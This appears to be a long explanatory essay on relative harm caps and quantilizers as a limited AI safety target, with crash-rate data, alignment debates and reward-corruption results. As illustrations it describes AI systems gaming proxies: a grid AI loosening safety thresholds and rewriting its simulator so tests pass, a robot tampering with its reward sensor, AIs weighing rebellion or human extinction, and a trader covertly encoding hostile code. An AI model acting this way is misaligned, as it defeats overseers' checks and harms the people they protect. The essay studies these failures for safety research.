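The current policy scores zero on this test, so the best policy can't score lower. The new policy falls back on the old one where the model is unreliable and improves on it where the model is accurate. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general, and offer an approximation.

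As with the quantilizer, the best choice may be random. In one example, the current policy earns 2 if the world works one way and 1 if it works another. Option A earns 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, while option B earns 2 in both. Either option alone might gain nothing over the current policy, but tossing a coin between them gains half a point on average in either case.

This guarantee is stronger than a relative harm cap in one respect, because it covers overall performance and allows no multiple. But Petrik and colleagues assume that the reward is known and that only how the world works is uncertain. Relative harm caps address the opposite problem, where the reward leaves out something important. If the reward in a hospital's records omits a side effect, a policy can pass the test and still make patients worse off.

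The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a similar standard, the Hippocratic principle, for an AI that acts on behalf of a user. Roughly, the AI should leave the user no worse off in expectation, by the user's own standards, than if the user had acted alone. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the principle as an example of a desideratum, a property that researchers would define precisely and then prove that an algorithm has. To satisfy the principle, an AI must know or infer a good deal about what the user wants. A quantilizer doesn't need this knowledge, but its guarantee is weaker.

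### The careful and competent driver

Driving is a rare case in which lawmakers have written down a human standard and researchers have measured machines against people. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which means a multiple of at most one with a select group of humans as the baseline. They must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The official legislation site still lists the section of the Act that requires these principles as not in force.

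The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, recounts how hard it was to pick the human. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had put forward three candidates:

- a competent and careful driver
- a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat

Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on other points. The government chose the standard of a careful and competent driver, which it regards as higher than that of an average driver, because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or only sometimes careful. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported this standard and 39% had opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

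There is no agreed definition of such a driver. The Dutch vehicle authority defines one as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British draft instead describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met the target, and officials have to decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road before collision figures are available.

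Larger deployments in the United States have had good results. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same places, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. Quartz (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles.

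Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny bumps, which human drivers seldom mention to anyone. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each incident description and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared these Waymo crashes with police records from the same areas, excluding motorways.

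| Event | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Running into the car ahead (two-vehicle crashes) | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Fatal crash | 0 | 0.02 |

The measured rate of police-reportable crashes for Waymo's cars is 0.32 times the average human driver's. Teoh and colleagues note that their human figures include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. If a careful and competent driver crashes a third as often as the average one, Waymo's cars only roughly match that driver, which would just meet the British standard.

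### What crash rates leave out

A crash rate uses a single cost function that treats every crash as equally harmful. The quantilizer's cap covers every cost function at once, so it also limits each kind of crash separately, which a low total crash rate does not do. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the mix of crashes is quite different when no human is driving. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half of the share among human drivers, depending on how Jang counted. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a much smaller share. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually the one that was hit.

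Other kinds of crash must therefore make up a larger share of the total, even if their rate per mile has fallen too. For some groups of road users, there are too few crashes to compare the rates reliably. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69 times. Kusano and colleagues, however, found significantly fewer crashes in which cyclists were injured. Under the British draft, manufacturers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. This standard is closer to the quantilizer's cap than an overall rate is.

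Many driverless cars are also empty, which complicates the comparison with human drivers. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Fewer people aboard means fewer injuries, which is a real reduction in harm but little evidence of better driving. According to Jang, empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injured someone.

The figures are weakest on rare disasters. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without one. At the human rate, they would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and about a third of the time they would have had none by luck. By the usual 95% standard, the record is consistent with a fatal crash rate up to 2.7 times the human one. Waymo (2026) also reported no serious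 or fatal crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it would have expected about 1.2 from a typical driver. The longer record that Quartz described is much better evidence about serious injuries as a group, though all of it comes from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

For disasters that human drivers hardly ever cause, no feasible amount of driving could show that driverless cars do no worse. Suppose people cause a crash that kills fifty or more once in every 100 billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause such crashes no more often, the cars would have to drive about 300 billion miles without one. At 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's rate in 2026, that would take more than 1,400 years.

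Even this calculation assumes that each mile is an independent trial. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a company can send the same software to its whole fleet overnight. If an update contains a fault that appears only in heavy snow, thousands of cars could fail in the same storm, and the miles they drove before the update would not have revealed the fault.

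## Why bounded harm is weaker than value alignment

Capping an AI's harm relative to a human's guarantees less than value alignment does, because the cap limits only losses and gives little assurance of gains. It also requires less knowledge of human values, since designers can impose it without knowing what harm is.

### Two agents under one cap

Suppose a water company wants an AI to choose its maintenance plans. When its engineers choose, 90% of the plans are useful, 9.9% are poor and 0.1% are disastrous. Under a cap of ten that holds for every cost function, the AI can choose each kind of plan at most ten times as often as the engineers do. A useful plan gains the company 10 units, a poor plan loses 1, and a disastrous plan loses 1,000.

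| Who chooses | Useful | Poor | Disastrous | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | Gain of 7.9 |
| Aligned agent | 100% | 0% | 0% | Gain of 10 |
| Hostile agent | 0% | 99% | 1% | Loss of 11 |

The aligned agent picks useful plans only slightly more often than the engineers do, so it stays well within the cap. The hostile agent also satisfies the cap, but its expected harm is 10.99, exactly ten times the engineers' 1.099 and the most the cap allows. A 0.1-quantilizer would behave the same way if its score ranked the worst plans highest, since the disastrous and poor plans together make up exactly a tenth of the engineers' choices.

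A smaller multiple would guarantee some useful work. If a cost function assigns a harm of 1 to every plan that isn't useful and 0 to the rest, the engineers' expected harm is 0.1. With a multiple of m, the AI's expected harm is then at most 0.1m, so at least a fraction 1 − 0.1m of its plans must be useful. That is 80% for a multiple of two, 50% for five and 0% for ten. With a multiple of 100, the cap would guarantee useful work only if the engineers chose useful plans more than 99% of the time.

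An AI that mostly chooses poor plans may also be hard to catch. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should actively help people flourish, calls this kind of gap in safety work "floor without ceiling". A model can obey every safety constraint and still cause subtle harm over years of use. For example, people might mistake the effects of a decade of slightly bad maintenance at a waterworks for bad luck, whereas a disaster there would make the news.

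### An agent with good values can break the cap

An aligned AI can break a cap on harm without harming anyone if the cap covers every cost function, because such a cap limits how often the AI takes any action, harmful or not. If engineers use the best repair method on only one job in 1,000, an AI under a cap of ten can use it on at most one job in 100. An aligned AI that used it on every job would break the cap.

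Sometimes the better choice harms some people. Suppose an operation gives 99 out of 100 patients ten more years of life and kills the other, who loses 20 years. Doctors are cautious and recommend it to one in 1,000 eligible patients. An AI that shares the patients' values might recommend it to all of them, for an average gain of 9.7 years each. If every patient accepts the advice, deaths in surgery rise by a factor of 1,000, from 1 per 100,000 eligible patients to 1,000 per 100,000. Capping the AI's harm at ten times the doctors' would limit it to recommending the operation to one patient in 100, which would reduce the average gain to about five weeks.

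A definition of harm that averages before comparing, like Taylor's, would count this operation as harmless. The cap still forbids the AI's policy, because the cap has to hold for a cost function that counts only deaths in surgery.

Neither bounded harm nor value alignment implies the other, since the hostile agent at the water company satisfies the cap without good values and the AI that recommends the operation breaks it despite having them. The cap guarantees less about outcomes, because it allows results far worse than the human's, but it is sometimes the stricter requirement.

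### Does limiting harm already require human values?

Some researchers doubt that anyone can limit a powerful AI's effects without first teaching it what people care about. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of low impact that would stop a powerful AI from changing the world much even if its goal were dangerous. Armstrong later argued that any such definition must depend on human values.

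A powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world, if only because people react to its existence. It therefore has to distinguish acceptable effects from unacceptable ones, and Armstrong argued that an effect's physical size doesn't show which it is. Suppose an AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth, enough to alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace far less mass. An AI that minimized physical impact might therefore kill everyone if that helped it to correct the orbits.

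Even a narrow task can raise such choices. An AI that builds a swarm of tiny machines to copy a strawberry cell by cell must then decide whether to hand the machines over to people, and to which people. Armstrong concluded that an AI able to make all these trade-offs acceptably would already contain so much of human preferences that little would be left to align.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that a safe AI would contain some information about human values but thought this showed little, since even GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, contained a great deal of it. Shah rejected the further claim that designers must build in all human values. An AI could instead act as a well-motivated assistant would. If its work will determine which of two new AI systems people use, it can explain the likely consequences and ask which they prefer. If their answer depends on the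 order of the questions, it can ask how they would like the questions to be presented.

Another participant in the discussion compared two requests that a user, Alice, might make of an assistant. If she asks it to help as much as it can, avoid anything she would consider catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt, a careful assistant can manage by watching her and asking questions. If she asks it to turn her preferences into a formula and maximize that formula in every possible situation, its job is much harder, and a single misunderstanding could be disastrous. The participant also distinguished knowing social norms from being motivated to respect them. An AI can learn complicated norms from videos, and training it to respect them may take no more effort than if they were simple.

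Asking people what they want works less well when asking can itself cause harm. One critic imagined a user receiving a message from a friend with a new moral argument, which a hostile AI may have designed to persuade. Showing the user the message and asking what they think could be enough to manipulate them. Shah considered most such cases a separate problem, because the AI knows what the user wants, but conceded that full knowledge of human values could help against some threats. People who are unsure what they value are easier to threaten, since more kinds of threat might work on them.

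Shah had also argued that it is hard for a limit on impact to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still be useful. In a 2021 episode of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, the host asked what, other than human concern, distinguishes a hurricane steered into a major city from changes that nobody minds. Victoria Krakovna, who researches impact measures, largely agreed that a measure can't be both useful and independent of values.

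A relative harm cap draws on human values through its human baseline, so nobody has to write them down. People don't kill everyone to correct a planet's orbit, so an AI under the cap wouldn't either, however its score treats orbits. Shah's reply is convincing for work that people already do or that can wait for an answer, but Armstrong's objection is harder to dismiss where there is no human precedent. For example, nobody has yet had to decide who should own machines that can build anything, so a baseline for that decision would be largely guesswork.

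### Moral principles that endanger people

An AI can follow moral principles and still be dangerous. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro calls an AI morally aligned if it largely follows plausible moral rules and can apply them to almost any choice. An AI is safe if it doesn't unduly harm people and, above all, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe such as extinction. An abusive chatbot that talks only to a few unbothered researchers is safe without being morally aligned. An AI that sacrifices many test subjects for the greater good is unsafe, though it may be moral by some standards.

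D'Alessandro focuses on deontology, a family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions, because its rules against harm make it look like the safest choice. Many deontologists hold that only a far larger benefit can justify a harm. Anyone who has a child brings about a life with both pain and pleasure, so this rule appears to forbid having children unless the pleasure vastly outweighs the pain. Some philosophers accept that conclusion.

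An AI that believed creating people is wrong might see human extinction as desirable. If it expected people to use it to fill the galaxy with new minds, it might judge that disabling ten billion people now is a lesser wrong than helping to create 10²³ people later. Many versions of deontology would forbid it to attack anyone, but it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and convincing a small group of powerful leaders might be enough.

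The paralysis argument, made by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, starts from the same asymmetry. As in the butterfly-effect objection to quantilizers, almost any action has distant effects, including on which people are born and what they suffer. If harms count for much more than benefits, the best course is to do as little as possible. An AI that minimized a cost function, which leaves out benefits, might well conclude that people should die out. A relative harm cap doesn't push an AI toward that conclusion, because it limits harm without rewarding the AI for reducing it further.

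Absolute prohibitions are hard to add to an AI's moral rules. Almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any such risk would leave the AI unable to act. A ban on risks above some threshold avoids that problem, but it gives the AI no reason to choose the less harmful of two forbidden actions, such as causing a thousand deaths instead of extinction. D'Alessandro also points out that any threshold would be arbitrary. A relative harm cap lets the AI act by permitting the risks that people already take, but the choice of multiple is just as arbitrary.

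An AI that wiped out people who wanted to live would not be value-aligned in the full sense, since its goals would conflict with theirs. D'Alessandro's argument is therefore about principles that seem good enough to adopt. To trust an AI's morals, people need to be confident that its rules are correct, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them properly, and that its approximations are sound when it can't apply them exactly. If each of these has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

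*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents simple models in which imperfect alignment can lead to catastrophe even though researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. In one example, a score rises with both the number of meals a kitchen serves and customer satisfaction, but the highest attainable score comes from giving up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The models don't show how likely catastrophe is, which would depend on which imperfect scores designers tend to produce.

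### What other limited goals constrain

Satisficing is one of several other proposed targets that fall short of value alignment. A satisficing AI stops at a good enough score, but satisficing doesn't restrict how it gets there. MIRI gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. This could meet a target for cancer rates, but a quantilizer would rarely choose it because people would rarely try it.

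A bounded utility function limits how much an AI can gain from success. Suppose an AI gets no credit for paper clips beyond the hundredth. It has no reason to make a million, but it can never be quite sure that it has made a hundred, and its expected reward still rises with its confidence. It might therefore go on building sensors and guarding the clips to raise that confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%.

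*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims for corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the AI or shut it down. It proposes an agent with five separate goals: deferring to people, keeping its off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task for a bounded reward. The goals are strictly ranked, so success at the task can't make up for resisting a shutdown. If the AI learns each goal with only a small error and plans nearly optimally, the probability that it violates any safety requirement stays below a limit. This limit is absolute rather than relative to a human's behavior.

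Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AIs cautious about money and other resources, so that an AI with bad goals would prefer a modest payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Its running example values wealth of w dollars as follows:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

The value the AI places on wealth approaches 1 as its wealth grows, so $1,000 is worth almost as much to it as the whole universe. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promises, an offer of $394 is worth slightly more than the rebellion. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $394 could be paid out over time as about ten cents a day. A risk-neutral AI, which values every extra dollar equally, would want more than half the universe.

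The arrangement fails if the AI is too confident of winning. If it has a 52% chance of success and a 51% chance of being paid, no offer is large enough, because even unlimited wealth is worth no more than 1 to the AI. One reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that the arrangement would remove useful warnings, because weaker AIs would take the money and the first rebellion would come from an AI that nobody could stop.

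Risk aversion might also be difficult to instil. Developers can train an AI only on small gambles, but they need its caution to carry over to a real chance of taking over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously at low stakes. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to choices with astronomically high stakes. These results are encouraging, but a model's choices in a test are limited evidence of what a more capable AI would do if it could gain real power.

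Combining risk aversion with good values can be dangerous. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was risk-averse about it would put enormous weight on avoiding the worst futures. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

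| Target | What it constrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | The score the AI has to reach | How it reaches that score |
| Bounded utility | How much extra success counts | Extreme efforts to be certain of success |
| Corrigibility | How the AI responds to correction | Mistakes by the people correcting it |
| Risk aversion | Which gambles over resources appeal to the AI | Harm when the AI is confident of winning |
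| Relative harm cap | How much likelier an action is than with a human | Harm that people already do, and failure to do good |

The relative harm cap is the only one of the five that limits every kind of harm regardless of what the AI wants or expects, but it may be the hardest to build. One of the proposal's authors wrote on Forethought's newsletter, in reply to a reader, that training a quantilizer is an open problem.

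### Whether to settle for the weaker target

The main argument for settling for bounded harm is that designers can't specify everything they want. Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information it would take to specify a safe score for an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software. Describing a single safe future in full might take terabytes. Any one future is unlikely to be attainable, so the score would have to cover millions or billions of alternatives. The calculation assumes that designers' preferences have little pattern, which probably exaggerates the task, although Marklund and colleagues argue that the ability to generalize wouldn't reduce it much.

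A constrained AI can still be valuable even when its score is very crude. Under mild conditions, for any amount of information above zero, some score carrying that much information lets an AI improve on a harmless starting point, provided the AI is kept close enough to that starting point. In the grid example, an AI rewarded for fewer outages loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Competent grid engineers would hardly ever do either, so an AI under a cap of ten would hardly ever do them either, even with this flawed score.

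D'Alessandro also argues that safety should come before morality when the two conflict because extinction is permanent, while people can usually undo a safety measure. Morality may also not be the only thing that matters, or there may be no true moral principles for an AI to follow. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought people would be right to resist them, and D'Alessandro thinks people could also be right to resist an AI that reached the same conclusion. The argument covers only serious risks of catastrophe, so it doesn't imply that safety should outweigh morality in every decision.

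Value alignment also leaves open whose values the AI would have. An AI that faithfully served a small group could impose that group's wishes on everyone else, perhaps permanently. Some people therefore prefer AIs with deliberately limited goals to AIs that pursue anyone's values without limit. A relative harm cap helps prevent such a takeover only if the humans in the baseline would rarely seize power themselves.

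The main argument against settling for bounded harm is that the cap also limits the good an AI can do. People hope that a very capable AI will find solutions no human would think of, such as a cure for cancer. The cap suppresses rare discoveries as effectively as rare disasters, because it limits both to the same multiple of the human rate.

A cap based on human behavior also permits wrongs that people commonly commit. *Positive Alignment* objects that talk of safety can hide the values built into it. A model that refuses to help build a bomb causes little controversy, but the same model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. If the people in the baseline routinely run factory farms, the cap lets the AI run them too, and any multiple above one lets it cause more suffering than they do.

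A limit on harm also doesn't show how to reach a good future. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* raises this objection against limits on an AI's impact. Competition encourages developers to drop safety measures that require extra computing power or training time, and it would also encourage them to drop the cap if a capped AI earned less than an uncapped one. The cap also doesn't limit the AIs of developers who reject it.

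One compromise is to use limited AIs temporarily to help researchers align stronger ones. Forethought suggests paying risk-averse AIs for this work and delaying payment until people can judge the results. A capped AI could also do this work, but the cap would limit its chance of success. If human researchers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the crucial idea in any one attempt, an AI with a tenfold cap would have at most a 1 in 100 chance. It would probably need many attempts, each with some chance of doing harm.

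## How the multiple grows over many decisions

A cap on the harm from each decision does not hold over a lifetime of decisions. If an AI may take each action up to m times as often as a human would, it could complete a long series of actions far more than m times as often. Harm that requires such a series can grow by the same factor.

### From one choice to a long series

In the delivery example, the driver passes the school on 5 mornings in 100 and the 0.1-quantilizer on 50. If the mornings are independent, the driver passes it on all five mornings of a week in about one week in 3.2 million, and the quantilizer in about one week in 32. The quantilizer is therefore ten times as likely as the driver to pass the school on a given morning, but 100,000 times as likely to pass it every morning of the week. If harm occurs only when the van passes on all five mornings, for instance because the crossing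 guard then resigns, the quantilizer's expected harm is 100,000 times the driver's.

In general, let a history be everything the AI does and observes over T decisions. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of each action and each response from the world, given all that came before. The world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so the responses cancel when we divide the AI's probability by the human's. Write Q_t and h_t for the AI's and the human's probabilities at decision t:

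$$\frac{P_{\text{AI}}(\text{history})}{P_{\text{human}}(\text{history})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t(a_t)}{h_t(a_t)} \;\le\; m^T$$

The expected harm of a whole history is therefore at most m^T times the human's. With a multiple of 2 per decision, this limit passes 1,000 times the human's expected harm after 10 decisions and one billion times after 30.

An AI reaches the limit only if every action in the history is as likely as the cap allows, but that can easily happen. Suppose a person chooses between two options by tossing a coin, 30 times in a row, and a 0.5-quantilizer takes the higher-scoring option each time. The quantilizer is then certain to produce a history that the person would produce about once in a billion attempts.

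The multiple also means little until designers say how much behaviour counts as one decision. With a cap of 2 on each character, an assistant could be up to 2³⁰⁰ times as likely as a human to write a particular 300-character message, compared with at most twice as likely if the cap applied to the whole message. Best-of-ten sampling selects whole answers, so its multiple of ten applies to each answer, and the limit over a conversation of 30 answers is 10³⁰. If many copies of an AI act at once, T has to include all their decisions.

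### Choosing numbers and choosing pairs

Taylor showed the difference with a game in which a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The human baseline is equally likely to name any number, and the AI plays twice. The AI can pick at random from the top 12.5% in each game separately, so that both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Or it can treat the two numbers as one action and pick at random from the top 12.5% of pairs, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

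Now suppose that all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875.

| Who chooses | Chance of a harmful pair | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 in 64 | 1.00 |
| AI, top 12.5% of pairs | 1 in 8 | 1.67 |
| AI, top 12.5% in each game | Certain | 1.88 |

Choosing actions for the two games separately causes 64 times as much harm as the baseline, although the multiple in each game is only 8. Choosing them as a pair causes 8 times as much, which is the most possible under any cost function. MIRI conceded this weakness of separate choices in repeated games when it announced the quantilizer. Choosing pairs is safer but lowers the score by about 0.2 points over two games, and by much more over a long series.

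### When harm simply adds up

The problem disappears if each decision does its own separate harm and the total is the sum. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the single-decision cap applies to each term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}\Big[\sum_t c_t(a_t)\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[c_t(a_t)] \;\le\; m \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[c_t(a_t)]$$

If every pass by the school does 100 units of harm regardless of what happens on other mornings, the driver's expected harm over 200 mornings is 1,000 and the quantilizer's is 10,000. Both totals grow with the number of mornings, but the quantilizer's stays at ten times the driver's.

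Taylor warned that assuming harm adds up across decisions can be disastrously wrong, and gave the example of an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. In the human baseline, buying and selling are equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. Suppose the AI sells whenever the next bit of a hostile AI's source code is a 1, and buys whenever it is a 0. Each trade is only twice as likely as under the baseline, so the assumption implies that this AI is at most twice as harmful as a trader who tosses a coin. But the hostile program is certain to run, and coin tosses would almost never have produced it. The limit on the probability ratio for the whole history is 2^1,000,000, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

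The example proves that disaster can be certain even when every decision has a modest cap, but not that a quantilizer would cause one. Taylor noted that quantilizing each trade independently would not, since each trade would then follow the profit available that minute, and trades chosen this way have no tendency to spell out programs.

That reassurance depends on the AI scoring each trade by itself. Suppose instead that it scores each trade by its expected profit over the following years. If running the program would raise this profit, and the AI expects its later trades to complete the program, then the trade that encodes the program's next bit always scores higher. With two equally likely options, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes the higher-scoring one, so it would write the program.

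Taylor left open whether an assumption weaker than "harms simply add up" would allow ordinary independent quantilization but still rule out the trader who writes code.

### When one choice changes the next situation

Adding up harms also isn't enough if the AI's choices affect which situations it meets later. Suppose there is a row of 30 doors with a hazard behind the last one. At each door, a person is equally likely to go through or go home, so the person reaches the hazard about once in a billion attempts. An AI allowed a multiple of 2 at each door can go through every door every time. It then reaches the hazard over a billion times as often as the person, even though there is only one harm to count and no hidden code.

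Something similar happens in more realistic simulations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied an AI that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. Its proxy objective puts too much weight on the price of insulin. One policy (a rule for choosing actions in each situation) tended to give slightly less insulin than the starting policy. Each dose looked close to normal, but the patients' typical blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

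Laidlaw and colleagues compared two ways of restraining such an AI. One penalizes it for choosing different actions than the starting policy would in the same situation, and the other for spending its time in different situations than the starting policy would. The table shows the true score, which the AI did not see during training, and higher scores are better. Each trained policy's score is the median of five training runs, and policies trained with a penalty use the penalty strength that worked best.

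| Simulation | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the penalty on actions prevented the collapse but didn't improve on the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee a lower limit on the change in true score. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the two penalties are equivalent, because its answer doesn't affect which question comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools. These penalties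 are softer than a cap with a fixed multiple, and designers who can't see the true score would have trouble finding the best strength for them.

### Kosoy's quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended the quantilizer to situations that depend on earlier choices. Kosoy modeled these situations as a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a limited number of states, and its current state and action determine the probability of each next state.

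Kosoy assumes that each state has its own unknown harm of zero or more, and that total harm is an average over time, with later times usually counting for less. Total harm therefore has the same form as the score, so all that matters about a policy is the share of time it spends in each state, weighted in the same way. If the AI's share for every state is at most m times the human's, its expected harm is also at most m times the human's, by the same argument as for a single decision. In the row of doors, a multiple of 2 would let the AI spend at most twice as much time with the hazard as the person does.

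The *quantilal* policy balances the score against this ratio. Let z(s) be the share of time in state s, R(s) the proxy score there, and η the most harm that the designers think the human's behaviour does on average. The policy maximizes

$$\sum_s z_{\text{AI}}(s)\,R(s) \;-\; \eta \times \max_s \frac{z_{\text{AI}}(s)}{z_{\text{human}}(s)}$$

The second term is the worst possible harm, so the whole expression gives the minimum guaranteed result. If the score is 0.9, η is 0.05 and the largest ratio is 4, the AI is guaranteed to score at least 0.7. Here, designers choose η, which determines the multiple, though Kosoy notes that setting a limit on harm directly gives almost the same problem.

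*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an algorithm that finds this policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples. Taking a top fraction of states would not work, because an agent may have to pass through poor states to reach good ones. The unknowns in the linear program are the shares of time the AI spends taking each action in each state. One set of constraints makes these shares consistent with how the states lead to one another, and another keeps the AI out of states the human never visits. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When the weight on later times shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the policy can depend on the current state alone, but it may have to choose actions at random, which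 an ordinary maximizer never has to do.

Computing a lifetime cap is therefore not inherently much harder than ordinary planning, but the assumption about cost is demanding. If the states in the stock-market example record only prices and shareholdings, they don't capture the danger in the file, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Adding the file's contents to the state would restore the guarantee, but a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, which is too many even for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states. The designers would also have to know in advance that the file mattered.

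The algorithm also takes the Markov decision process and the human's behaviour as given. Kosoy listed as future work the cases where the AI has to learn how the world works, learn the human's policy from an advisor, or act without seeing the full state.

### One random choice for the whole future

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to a different problem, in which the reward signal is wrong in a few states. In its example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so a robot that maximized reward would stay there.

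Their simplest quantilizing agent visits every state, makes a list of those where the observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random, and stays there for good. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose a fraction f of states is corrupt, and suppose good states are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states make the list. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ), and any other state on the list gives a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

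$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

This is largest when δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues show that conventional agents can lose almost everything under the same conditions.

The multiple doesn't compound here because the agent makes its random choice only once. But the baseline is an even spread over states and involves no human, so the result limits lost reward without comparing the agent with a person.

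The chance of reaching a corrupt state also depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that picks a random action reaches the corrupt state 99 times in 100, while one that picks a random state reaches it half the time.

Most tasks don't allow an agent to earn reward by standing still, so the agent has to choose among policies. Drawing at random from the high-scoring ones can fail because they may all lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to earn their reward from separate sets of states, and they choose each policy with probability proportional to the number of states in its set. A policy that earns reward in many states is less exposed to any one false reading. The guarantee weakens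 when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states. The procedure is also only theoretical, since it requires estimating the value of every fixed policy.

The experiment tested quantilizing agents on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but gave none. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

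| Goal tiles | Conventional learner | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1, so every threshold in the table leaves only the goal tiles and the corrupt one. An agent equally likely to choose any of these would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these averages, but the single-goal results fall well short at the higher thresholds. Individual runs also varied widely, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

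### The price of a lifetime cap

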